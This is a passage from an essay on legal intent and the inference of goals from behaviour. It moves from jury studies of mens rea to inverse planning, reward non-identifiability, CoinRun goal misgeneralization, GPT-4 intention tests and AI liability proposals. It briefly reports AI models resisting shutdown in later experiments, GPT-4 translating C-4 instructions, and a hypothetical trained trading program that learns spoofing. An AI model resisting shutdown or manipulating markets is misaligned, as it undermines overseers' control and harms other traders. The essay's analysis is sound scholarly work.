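Knobe's participants had no definition of "intentionally", whereas jurors usually receive some instruction. Most American states have adopted or borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that distinguishes four culpable states of mind: purpose, knowledge (here, that a result is practically certain), recklessness and negligence. A negligent person, unlike a reckless one, fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would.

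Early tests of whether ordinary people can tell these states of mind apart gave conflicting results. In 1992, 46 students at the University of Washington could reliably separate only intent from negligence, and reading the legal definitions did not help them. A few years later, Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people assigned more liability as the state of mind became more culpable. But in both studies each person read every version of the same story, which made it obvious what the researchers were varying.

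Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, avoided this problem. They wrote 30 stories about a man named John, such as one in which he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions that differed only in the middle sentence, one for each of the four states of mind and one in which John was blameless. Their experiments included 1,326 American adults. In the one that tested sorting, 201 people read one version of each story, with the definitions in front of them, and chose John's state of mind. The table shows their answers.

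| John's state of mind | Chose purposeful | Chose knowing | Chose reckless | Chose negligent | Chose blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Knowing | 9% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Reckless | 5% | 42% | 40% | 12% | 1% |
| Negligent | 2% | 5% | 31% | 48% | 15% |
| Blameless | 0% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 88% |

Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so the participants understood something about every category. But they called John's reckless acts "knowing" slightly more often than "reckless". Since each participant read six versions of each kind, one can also calculate how often a given answer was correct. When participants chose "knowing", John had acted knowingly only about 45% of the time.

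In many states, the distinction between knowing and reckless killing separates murder from manslaughter. In Colorado, a knowing killing can bring up to 48 years of mandatory prison, while a reckless one may bring only probation. The participants placed about 47% of the reckless versions in a more serious category and about 41% of the knowing versions in a less serious one, so their mistakes would have hurt some defendants and helped others.

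They did much better at separating knowledge from purpose. When John was practically certain he would cause harm but did not aim to, only 9% said he acted purposefully. By contrast, 82% of Knobe's participants said the chairman, who was in much the same position, acted intentionally. The stories and questions differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that people can tell an aim from a foreseen side effect if they have a separate word for each, and that they may otherwise use "intentionally" for both.

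### Whether better wording helps

In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues asked participants to rate how severely John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. Participants rated purposeful acts highest, then knowing and reckless acts about equally, then negligent ones. Ratings for knowing and reckless acts differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those the reckless act received the higher rating. Participants may have missed the difference between the two, or noticed it and thought it morally unimportant.

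Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, tried to separate these possibilities with another 1,613 people. They first simplified the definitions, for example by removing "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because someone who acts knowingly also disregards a risk. Correct answers rose from 40% to 47% for reckless acts and from 48% to 63% for negligent ones. But they fell from 88% to 78% for blameless acts, so participants more often found fault with a man who had done nothing wrong.

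The researchers then changed how the stories described recklessness. When John "realizes it is very likely" that harm will occur but acts anyway, 42% of participants recognised this as reckless, compared with 70% when he "realizes there is some risk" of it. This changed the facts as well as the wording, because "some risk" is further from certainty than "very likely". Across all the new phrases, accuracy for recklessness reached only 59%, even though earlier participants had found the nine stories relatively easy.

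Although people could now tell the reckless John from the knowing one more often, they still wanted to punish the two about equally. Ginther and colleagues concluded that most people see no clear moral difference between knowing that a harm is practically certain and taking a substantial, unjustified risk of it. A later article, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), gives a more optimistic account of people's ability to apply the Code's categories with little or no training. But participants in its experiments also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment in situations where legislatures and courts tend to require knowledge.

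All these tests were easier than a trial in one respect, because participants were told what John was thinking. No witness can testify that the accused was "practically certain" of a result. Jurors have to infer that from what he did, while two lawyers give them opposing accounts of it. But jurors also hear far more detail and discuss the case with one another, which may correct some mistakes. The experiments therefore measure how well individuals understand the categories, but don't show how well a jury can infer which one applies.

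### Starting from intent

People may also start by assuming that an act was intended. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) showed participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe either a deliberate act or an accident. Half of them had to answer quickly, and according to the website Shortcogs, they judged more of the acts to be deliberate than the other half did. Shortcogs also cites research that found a similar tendency in people who had drunk alcohol.

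In another of Rosset's studies, participants read 12 sentences describing acts. Some judged whether each act was intentional, and others judged whether it was pleasant. Those who judged intent later remembered more of the unintentional acts, perhaps because recognising them as unintentional had taken more effort. Rosset concluded that adults automatically assume behaviour is intentional and have to override this assumption to see an act as accidental.

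But a sentence like "He set the house on fire" doesn't establish whether the act was deliberate, so the experiment cannot show how often the assumption of intent is wrong. If most acts that people describe this way are deliberate, the assumption is a sensible starting point, like the 4 to 1 odds in the example of the shot from two metres. It becomes a bias if people set the initial odds of intent too high or fail to lower them when they learn about an ambulance call. Jurors also have days to think, which should make first impressions less important.

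Some of the effect may come from grammar. Other researchers have suggested that readers assume the subject of a sentence is acting on purpose. If so, it could matter whether a lawyer says that Franklin shot Collie through the door or that the pistol went off.

### What a bad outcome adds

Jurors know the outcome before they consider what the accused foresaw. In the Berlin case, H. complained that a risk that seems obvious after a crash may not have seemed obvious to the driver.

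A 2012 experiment by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, which Ginther and colleagues describe, gives some support to this worry. Participants read about an employer and a workman who was electrocuted during an emergency repair. The researchers varied the employer's estimate of the risk of injury from 3% to 100%. Even at 3%, 35% of the participants who read the reckless version concluded that he had acted intentionally. An employer who sees a 3% risk expects the repair to go well, so his foresight does not easily explain this answer. Participants may have been reacting to the injury itself, or to his willingness to risk someone else's life. To find out which, researchers would need to have another group judge an employer who took the same risk when no one was harmed.

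Shen and colleagues varied the harm across their stories. In a mild one, John throws a rock that bounces off a neighbour's window. Participants punished both purposeful and negligent acts more severely as the harm increased. They did not necessarily misjudge intent, because many people think that someone who causes more harm deserves more punishment even for the same state of mind.

### Whether rule-makers do better

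These results support part of Schauer's argument for rules. Two jurors can read the same sentence about John and put him in different categories, whereas a fixed presumption depends much less on who applies it. A legislature can also study thousands of cases at once and choose its rule before there is a particular victim to sympathize with.

But the people who write rules tend to make the same assumptions as the people who judge cases. The maxim that everyone intends the natural consequences of his acts looks very much like Rosset's default assumption made into law. Feuerbach's Bavarian code even presumed unlawful intent when someone set a fire, as Rosset's hurried participants might have. Once a legislature writes such an assumption into a rule, it applies to every defendant in the class, including those a jury would have recognized as exceptions.

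Expertise helps with some of this. Nine professors of criminal law sorted all 150 versions of Shen and colleagues' stories with 84% accuracy, far better than the public. But the researchers admitted that they might have had trouble distinguishing knowledge from recklessness when they wrote the stories. A professor can also know exactly what "reckless" means without knowing how many street racers accept a death, or how many people with 5 grams of heroin mean to sell it. Someone who writes a presumption needs to know those proportions, and without good data he has to rely on the same intuitions as a juror.

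If the concept of intent is partly moral, a rule cannot correct people's judgements simply by removing the moral element. Whoever writes the rule would first have to decide whether the law should follow the ordinary concept or replace it with a narrower one. A legislature that chooses the narrower concept can define it and still let juries apply it case by case, as *Woollin* does with virtual certainty. The sorting experiments suggest that jurors would then often have trouble telling knowledge from recklessness, but would seldom mistake a foreseen harm for one the accused was aiming at.

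## Why behaviour alone does not determine a goal

A juror could not infer a state of mind from conduct alone, even if they never confused knowledge with recklessness. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter cannot work out a person's beliefs and desires one at a time. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella with her. She may want to stay dry and believe that it will rain, but she would do the same if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract rain. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter has to assume that most of her beliefs are true and that her actions make sense in light of them.

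Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, extended this approach to anything whose behaviour it helps to predict. The observer works out what a rational agent in the thing's position would believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in a bear's head. An AI system's goal can be understood in the same way, as an outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, whether or not it has a mind.

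### Planning in reverse

Cognitive scientists have a mathematical version of this idea, called inverse planning. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do, and an observer reverses the process with Bayes' theorem, as in the example of the ambulance call:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of a goal, given the actions, is proportional to the probability that an agent with that goal would act this way, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand.

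Suppose someone walks along a wall towards a gap. There is a café behind the wall and a bus stop at its far end, and both are equally likely destinations at first. Someone going to the café would walk past the gap only 10% of the time, by mistake, while someone going to the bus stop would do so 90% of the time. If the walker passes the gap, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the bus stop. If the wall had no gap, everyone would have to walk to the end of it, so the odds would stay even after the same walk.

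Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Participants watched short animations of a figure moving through a maze with three possible goals, sometimes around a wall with a gap in it. When the animation stopped partway, they rated how likely each goal was. The researchers' model assumed that the figure usually took efficient routes but sometimes made mistakes. The best version's probabilities had a correlation above 0.9 with participants' average ratings. In one experiment, the model fit the ratings better when it allowed the figure to change its goal along the way.

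The close fit shows that people's judgements resemble inverse planning, at least in mazes, but not that the judgements are right, because an animated figure has no goal except the one the researchers had in mind. The model also depends on its assumption about efficient routes. If the walker always did the opposite of what served his purpose, the 10% and 90% would swap, and passing the gap would be evidence that he wanted to go to the café.

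### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more observation does not solve this problem. It remains even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation.

They divide the source of the behaviour into two parts. A reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how well it serves what the person wants. A planner, *p*, turns the reward function into a policy, π, which is a complete rule for what to do in each situation:

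*p*(*R*) = π

The planner, *p*, turns a reward function, *R*, into behaviour, π, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows π and wants to find *R*, but doesn't know *p*. Any reward function fits the behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the reward and produces π anyway.

Suppose a man can take or refuse a cigarette whenever someone offers him one, and he always takes it. At least four explanations fit:

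| How he chooses | Reward for taking | Reward for refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: he picks the higher reward | +1 | −1 | Takes it |
| Anti-rationally: he picks the lower reward | −1 | +1 | Takes it |
| Rationally, except that he cannot resist a cigarette | −1 | +1 | Takes it |
| By fixed habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Takes it |

The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with two signs reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If the reward function is also reversed, the two changes cancel:

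−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

However many choices a person makes, and however carefully a biographer describes the aims and weaknesses behind them, an opposite description predicts exactly the same choices.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle gives little reason to reject the opposite description, which is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and a program for *p* and *R* needs only two extra minus signs to produce −*p* and −*R*.

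Simplicity may even favour a wrong answer. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward can also compute the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The habit explanation is close to that minimum, because it consists of the policy plus a reward of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a human being probably needs to be longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

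The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct description of the man is a single symbol, but they would have to know that description first. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign can be written briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and found that these did not solve the problem.

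### What the theorem proves

With a few numbers, it is possible to see how much depends on the assumption about the planner. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the man wants to smoke or wants to refuse, and independently gives a probability *q* that he is rational and 1 − *q* that he is anti-rational. He takes the cigarette if he wants it and is rational, or if he doesn't want it and is anti-rational. Given that he took it, the probability that he wanted it is

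½*q* / (½*q* + ½(1 − *q*)) = *q*

If the observer is 99% sure that the man is rational, the conclusion is also 99% certain. If the observer has no idea whether he is rational, the probability that the conclusion is true stays at one half. Another thousand cigarettes will not change either figure if the man always chooses the same way.

The theorem therefore proves that behaviour is evidence of a goal only when combined with an assumption that does not come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting rationally and which aims are likely. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

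This is a problem for the claim that case-by-case inference relies on the facts alone, but it does not support fixed presumptions. An assumption that people usually choose what serves their aims does not attach an intent to any class of acts. It allows for exceptions, and it can lead to different conclusions about the same act in different circumstances, as it does for the walker when the wall has a gap and when it has none. A rule that everyone who takes a cigarette wants to smoke would also satisfy the theorem, but it would be wrong about every addict who is trying to quit.

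The man who always acts against his own wishes is unrealistic, but the theorem also applies to the addict. His family might point out that he has paid for a clinic and thrown away his lighter, but this is good evidence that he wants to stop only if they assume he was thinking more clearly at the clinic than at the party. Training rewards usually cannot rule out the strange explanations of an AI system's behaviour, because they depend on what the system does, so two systems that behave identically would receive identical rewards.

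### What a known planner reveals

Even an observer who knows how an agent chooses may not be able to identify its goal completely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible when the observer has this knowledge and unlimited data. It calls the reward "partially identifiable" when the data rule out some reward functions but leave several possible.

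One source of ambiguity is called potential shaping. Attach any number Φ to each situation, and change the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ by taking action *a*:

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. When an agent adds up its discounted rewards over time, the Φ added at each step is subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ for the starting situation. Every course of action from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the agent's choices do not change. For example, a robot that values only reaching its charger would move in the same way as one that also gains something from each step towards the charger and loses the same amount with each step away.

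An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than a perfect one. A perfectly rational shopper always chooses a £5 prize over a £4 prize and over a £1 prize, which shows the order of her preferences but not their strength. If a shopper makes more mistakes when two prizes are closer in value to her, how often she makes them also shows how far apart the values are. But an observer can work this out only by knowing how her mistakes depend on the values. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications.

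Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is often harmless. Someone programming a second robot to behave well in the same building does not need to know whether the first one values the journey. But the ambiguity can matter if the robot moves to a building where its actions have different results. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, a reward function that fits all the behaviour in the first setting may be almost arbitrary in the second.

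An agent's beliefs can cause a similar problem. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows that the system wants good outcomes and that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its current patients. The developers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the disease works fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the first would succeed in 80% and the second in 40%. The observer cannot predict the system's choice without knowing which model it uses. In other cases, the data rule out some choices in advance, which is useful if those choices are the dangerous ones.

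### The coin at the end of the level

If an observer can assume that an agent is competent, changing the agent's circumstances can distinguish between two goals that previously produced the same behaviour. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to collect a coin. The player normally starts at the left end of each level, and the coin is at the right end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, an AI agent that had learned to play the game ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

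During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the end would have made the same moves. The likelihood ratio between the two goals was 1, so even a million successful levels would not have helped an observer choose between them. To use invented figures, if the coin were moved, a coin-seeking agent might leave it behind in 2% of levels and an end-seeking agent in 98%. Seeing the agent leave the coin behind once would then multiply the odds that it was seeking the end rather than the coin by 49.

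Other agents trained on levels with the coin in many different places went after it wherever it was. This suggests that the first agent's behaviour came from its training and not from a general inability of such agents to chase coins.

The experiment still relies on an assumption about the planner. Perhaps the first agent wanted coins but could only recognise one at the end of a level. Researchers could test this by putting both a coin and another object there and seeing which the agent chose. They could not rule out an agent that wanted to avoid the right-hand end but always acted against its own wishes, since such an agent would run right in every test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the strong assumptions under which experiments can in principle identify a goal. The agent must see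 its whole environment, always choose the best action for its goal and carry that goal perfectly into new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Securing the outcome in advance

Ward and colleagues base a definition of intention on this kind of experiment. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

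In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for Bob, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. The definition therefore excludes oblique intent. It also implies, as Finnis and colleagues hold, that the surgeon in the craniotomy case does not intend the baby's death.

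The means to a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Ward and colleagues refine the definition for people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her tax bill, and no single benefit would be enough. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. This set includes all three benefits but not the charity newsletter she also receives.

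An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend this death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is.

An observer often cannot see an agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. The behavioural test therefore works if the agent is rational, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

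Ward and colleagues tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin if he was not allergic. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

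In another trial, researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple instead. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and then "banana", so by this test it intended the means as well as the end.

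In a third trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was already guaranteed, so by the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user named the explosive.

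The first explanation seems more natural, but the trial cannot establish it. The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the outcome was secure, but it also gave GPT-4 the subject of the text. A researcher could separate the two explanations by naming C-4 in both versions of the request. The later experiments on AI models that resisted shutdown also changed prompts to test motives, so they have the same problem. Ward and colleagues also ran only a handful of demonstrations, and they judged for themselves whether an answer had changed in meaning.

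An agent can meet the definition without planning ahead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) defends this for AI agents that learn by trial and error and then look up an action for each situation. It cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that someone acts with the intention of causing a result if he wants it, believes that the act might cause it, and acts because of that belief. People also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. If someone secured the result in advance, a well-trained agent may change course, whereas a sleepwalker would presumably keep walking. This is a reason not to equate such agents with sleepwalkers, who the law says do not act at all.

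### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask both which goal a system has and how strongly it pursues that goal. One approach measures how well the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a goal. Assuming that a mouse in a maze is pursuing the cheese helps to predict its turns if it reliably turns towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

This can confuse a weak goal with a weak ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

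goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task used by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler. Suppose two random blocks would make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that fully used its measuring ability would reach 17 cm. A model that builds a 16 cm tower scores 1/2 because its tower is halfway between those heights. The researchers estimated each model's full ability by testing each skill separately. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements.

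A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a system has some other goal, even if the system was able to do better. But the measure starts with a goal that the researchers have chosen, so they cannot use it to find out what else the system might have been pursuing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that observers can describe a goal in more or less detail. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any cheese. Another is that agents respond to one another. If one mouse sees another turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

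These difficulties are serious for anyone who wants a complete list of a system's goals, but they matter less when the question is about one specified outcome. A murder jury must decide whether the accused intended a death, not whether he also wanted it to be quick. Its answer still depends on assumptions about how he chooses, as Rajcic and Søgaard would point out.

Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, which they asked to find its way to a goal square in a grid. In some grids, they added a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in almost all of these grids but picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An observer might conclude that it also had a goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys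 with progress in games, and did not always suppress this association when the task made keys useless.

Internal evidence might help decide between explanations like these. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and infer from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confident behaviour that he has the better hand. Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but she makes the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the parts labelled "cards" and "behaviour" represent those things.

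A language model's internal states have no such labels, so Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the grid from them. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were sensible on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a false picture of the grid rather than from pursuing another goal. But the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the map was only a rough copy of whatever the model used. When the researchers edited the internal states at a single layer, the model's choice of moves did not change. The choice changed only when they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The map is therefore better evidence of what information the model contained than of how it chose its moves.

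## Trading algorithms and proposals to presume intent in AI systems

A language model's internal states are hard to interpret, but much trading software follows rules that a person wrote, and a court can treat those rules as evidence of what that person wanted. Such rules were important evidence in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeal against the first American criminal conviction for spoofing. A trader spoofs by placing an order on an exchange while planning to cancel it, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. The federal statute defines the offence as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

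Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other. In an example with invented prices, a contract is trading at $100. The program offers to sell 5 contracts at $100.02, then places orders to buy several hundred at slightly lower prices. Other traders see a surge in demand, and the price rises until someone buys the 5 contracts. The program cancels its large orders within milliseconds. It then does the same in reverse, using large sell orders to push the price down so that it can buy 5 contracts at $99.98.

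Coscia ran the programs for about ten weeks in 2011, placing over 450,000 large orders and making about $1.4 million, according to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017). A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received a three-year prison sentence, according to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

### Evidence of an intent to cancel

Coscia's large orders were real offers, which anyone quick enough could have accepted. Traders often cancel orders because prices change. The prosecution therefore had to prove that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* describes proving this intent as typically the hardest part of a spoofing case.

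The design of Coscia's programs was strong evidence of his intent. They cancelled the large orders after a set time, when the small order traded, or when someone accepted part of a large order. A trader who wants to buy 500 contracts is normally pleased to have bought the first 10, but Coscia's programs then withdrew the rest. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

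The trading record supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders.

Coscia's innocent explanation was that cancelling is normal. FindKnowDo's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Criminal Conviction for Spoofing* reports his side's argument that high-frequency traders commonly cancel 98% of their orders. The court replied that he could not complain that the law was vague as it applied to other people. That answers his constitutional argument, but the trading figures are a better answer to his argument about the evidence. If the 98% figure is right, ordinary high-frequency traders' orders trade 2% of the time, which is 25 times the rate for his large orders. His own small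 orders traded more than 400 times as often as his large ones. Large orders are harder to fill, but that alone is unlikely to explain so big a gap.

Some lawful orders also include an instruction to cancel. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is cancelled unless someone accepts all of it at once. The court distinguished such orders because traders design them to be executed if certain events occur, whereas Coscia's large orders, which were cancelled because they might trade, were "never intended to be filled at all".

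The two statistics are not fully independent. If hardly any large orders trade, the average trade will be much smaller than the average order, so the size ratio adds little to the fill rates. Park's testimony and the cancellation rules are separate evidence, and they make the case much stronger than the trading record alone. The court concluded that a rational jury could easily have found the intent, though no rule required it to.

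### Lists of signs

Legislatures and courts sometimes list the signs of a dishonest purpose in advance, without saying how much each one counts. One example is *Twyne's Case* (1601), which concerned an English statute against transferring property to defraud creditors. A man named Pierce owed Twyne £400 and another creditor £200. While the other creditor was suing him, Pierce secretly gave Twyne all his goods, worth £300. But Pierce kept the goods, sold some of them, and sheared the sheep and marked them as his own.

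Pierce really did owe Twyne the money, so the gift had an innocent explanation. But the court of Star Chamber found it fraudulent and listed the signs, which lawyers now call badges of fraud. Pierce gave away everything, even his clothes. He made the gift in secret, during a lawsuit, and kept using the goods. The deed also stated that the gift was honest, which the court thought suspicious because honest deeds do not usually need to include such a statement. Many American states now have statutes listing eleven such badges, several of which together can prove fraud, though one alone rarely does.

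The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 contains similar lists for market manipulation. One indicator is how far a trader's orders change the best displayed prices, or the apparent supply and demand, before the trader withdraws the orders. Regulators must take the indicators into account, but no indicator proves manipulation by itself. Such a list falls between a fixed presumption and open weighing, because the legislature decides in advance which facts deserve attention but leaves a regulator or court to decide what they show in each case.

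The European lists also serve a different purpose from the badges of fraud, because regulators do not need to prove intent under the regulation's main definition. An order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals, unless the trader shows that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Intent matters mainly for criminal penalties, which come under a separate directive.

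This difference matters if nobody planned the trades. Suppose a firm trains a program by trial and error to make as much money as possible, and the program learns to place large orders and cancel them. Its trading record might look just like Coscia's, but nobody would have asked for a decoy, and there might be no readable rule about when to cancel. A European regulator could still act against the firm, but an American prosecutor would have to find a person who intended to cancel the orders, and there may not be one.

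### Presuming that programs intend what is foreseeable

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that in such cases the law should presume that AI programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their ...". They think current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so if liability depends on intent, a company might escape it by using a program to do what an employee would otherwise have done. Their fixed presumption is close to the old maxim about natural consequences, which American courts can no longer use as a mandatory presumption against criminal defendants.

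Ayres and Balkin argue that the reasons for protecting people from presumptions of intent do not apply to programs. In American law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this rule, people might keep quiet about true and important matters for fear of making a mistake. A subjective test protects their liberty but lets some harmful speech go unpunished. A program has no liberty to protect, and it does not hold back for fear of a lawsuit.

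The companies that run programs can still fear liability. If a company has to pay for every false statement its chatbot makes, it may stop the chatbot from discussing public figures, and users will lose accurate information as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that speakers who defame someone with actual malice are liable even if other people wanted to hear what they said. But that does not show how cautious companies will become when nobody acted with malice. Ayres and Balkin's separate rule for the people responsible is a better protection against excessive caution.

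Under that rule, designers and operators must take reasonable care even where a person acting without a program would be liable only if they acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money, that higher standard still applies when they use a program. A company that builds a chatbot should choose its training data carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out and fix new problems as they appear. Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

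They also suggest a narrower rule, under which the law would find actual malice when a user writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it is true. Unlike the presumption about programs, this rule corresponds to a real state of mind, because a person who asks for damaging claims without caring whether they are true is reckless about the truth.

A court has since ruled on one of their examples. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI. It found no evidence that the company had been negligent or had acted with actual malice, and the journalist had not believed the statement. The court considered OpenAI's conduct and did not need to presume anything about ChatGPT's intent.

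The legal precedent that Ayres and Balkin cite for their presumption is narrower than the presumption. They note that the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate civil wrongs such as battery, already ascribes intent to people who injure others. But the passage they cite applies only to someone who *knows* that a consequence is certain or substantially certain. A false accusation by a chatbot may be foreseeable even if it happens in only one answer out of 10,000. The proposal therefore extends ascribed intent from consequences known to be nearly certain to foreseeable risks, much as *Smith* did for people in 1960.

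### Looking for intent in the program

Another approach is to define intent so that a court can look for it in the program. Ashton (2020), in *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*, proposes that a program directly intends a result if it desires the result and chooses an action that can foreseeably cause it. Ashton treats a result as desired if the program's value function favours it. Many programs that learn by trial and error have a value function, which estimates the future reward the program can expect from each situation.

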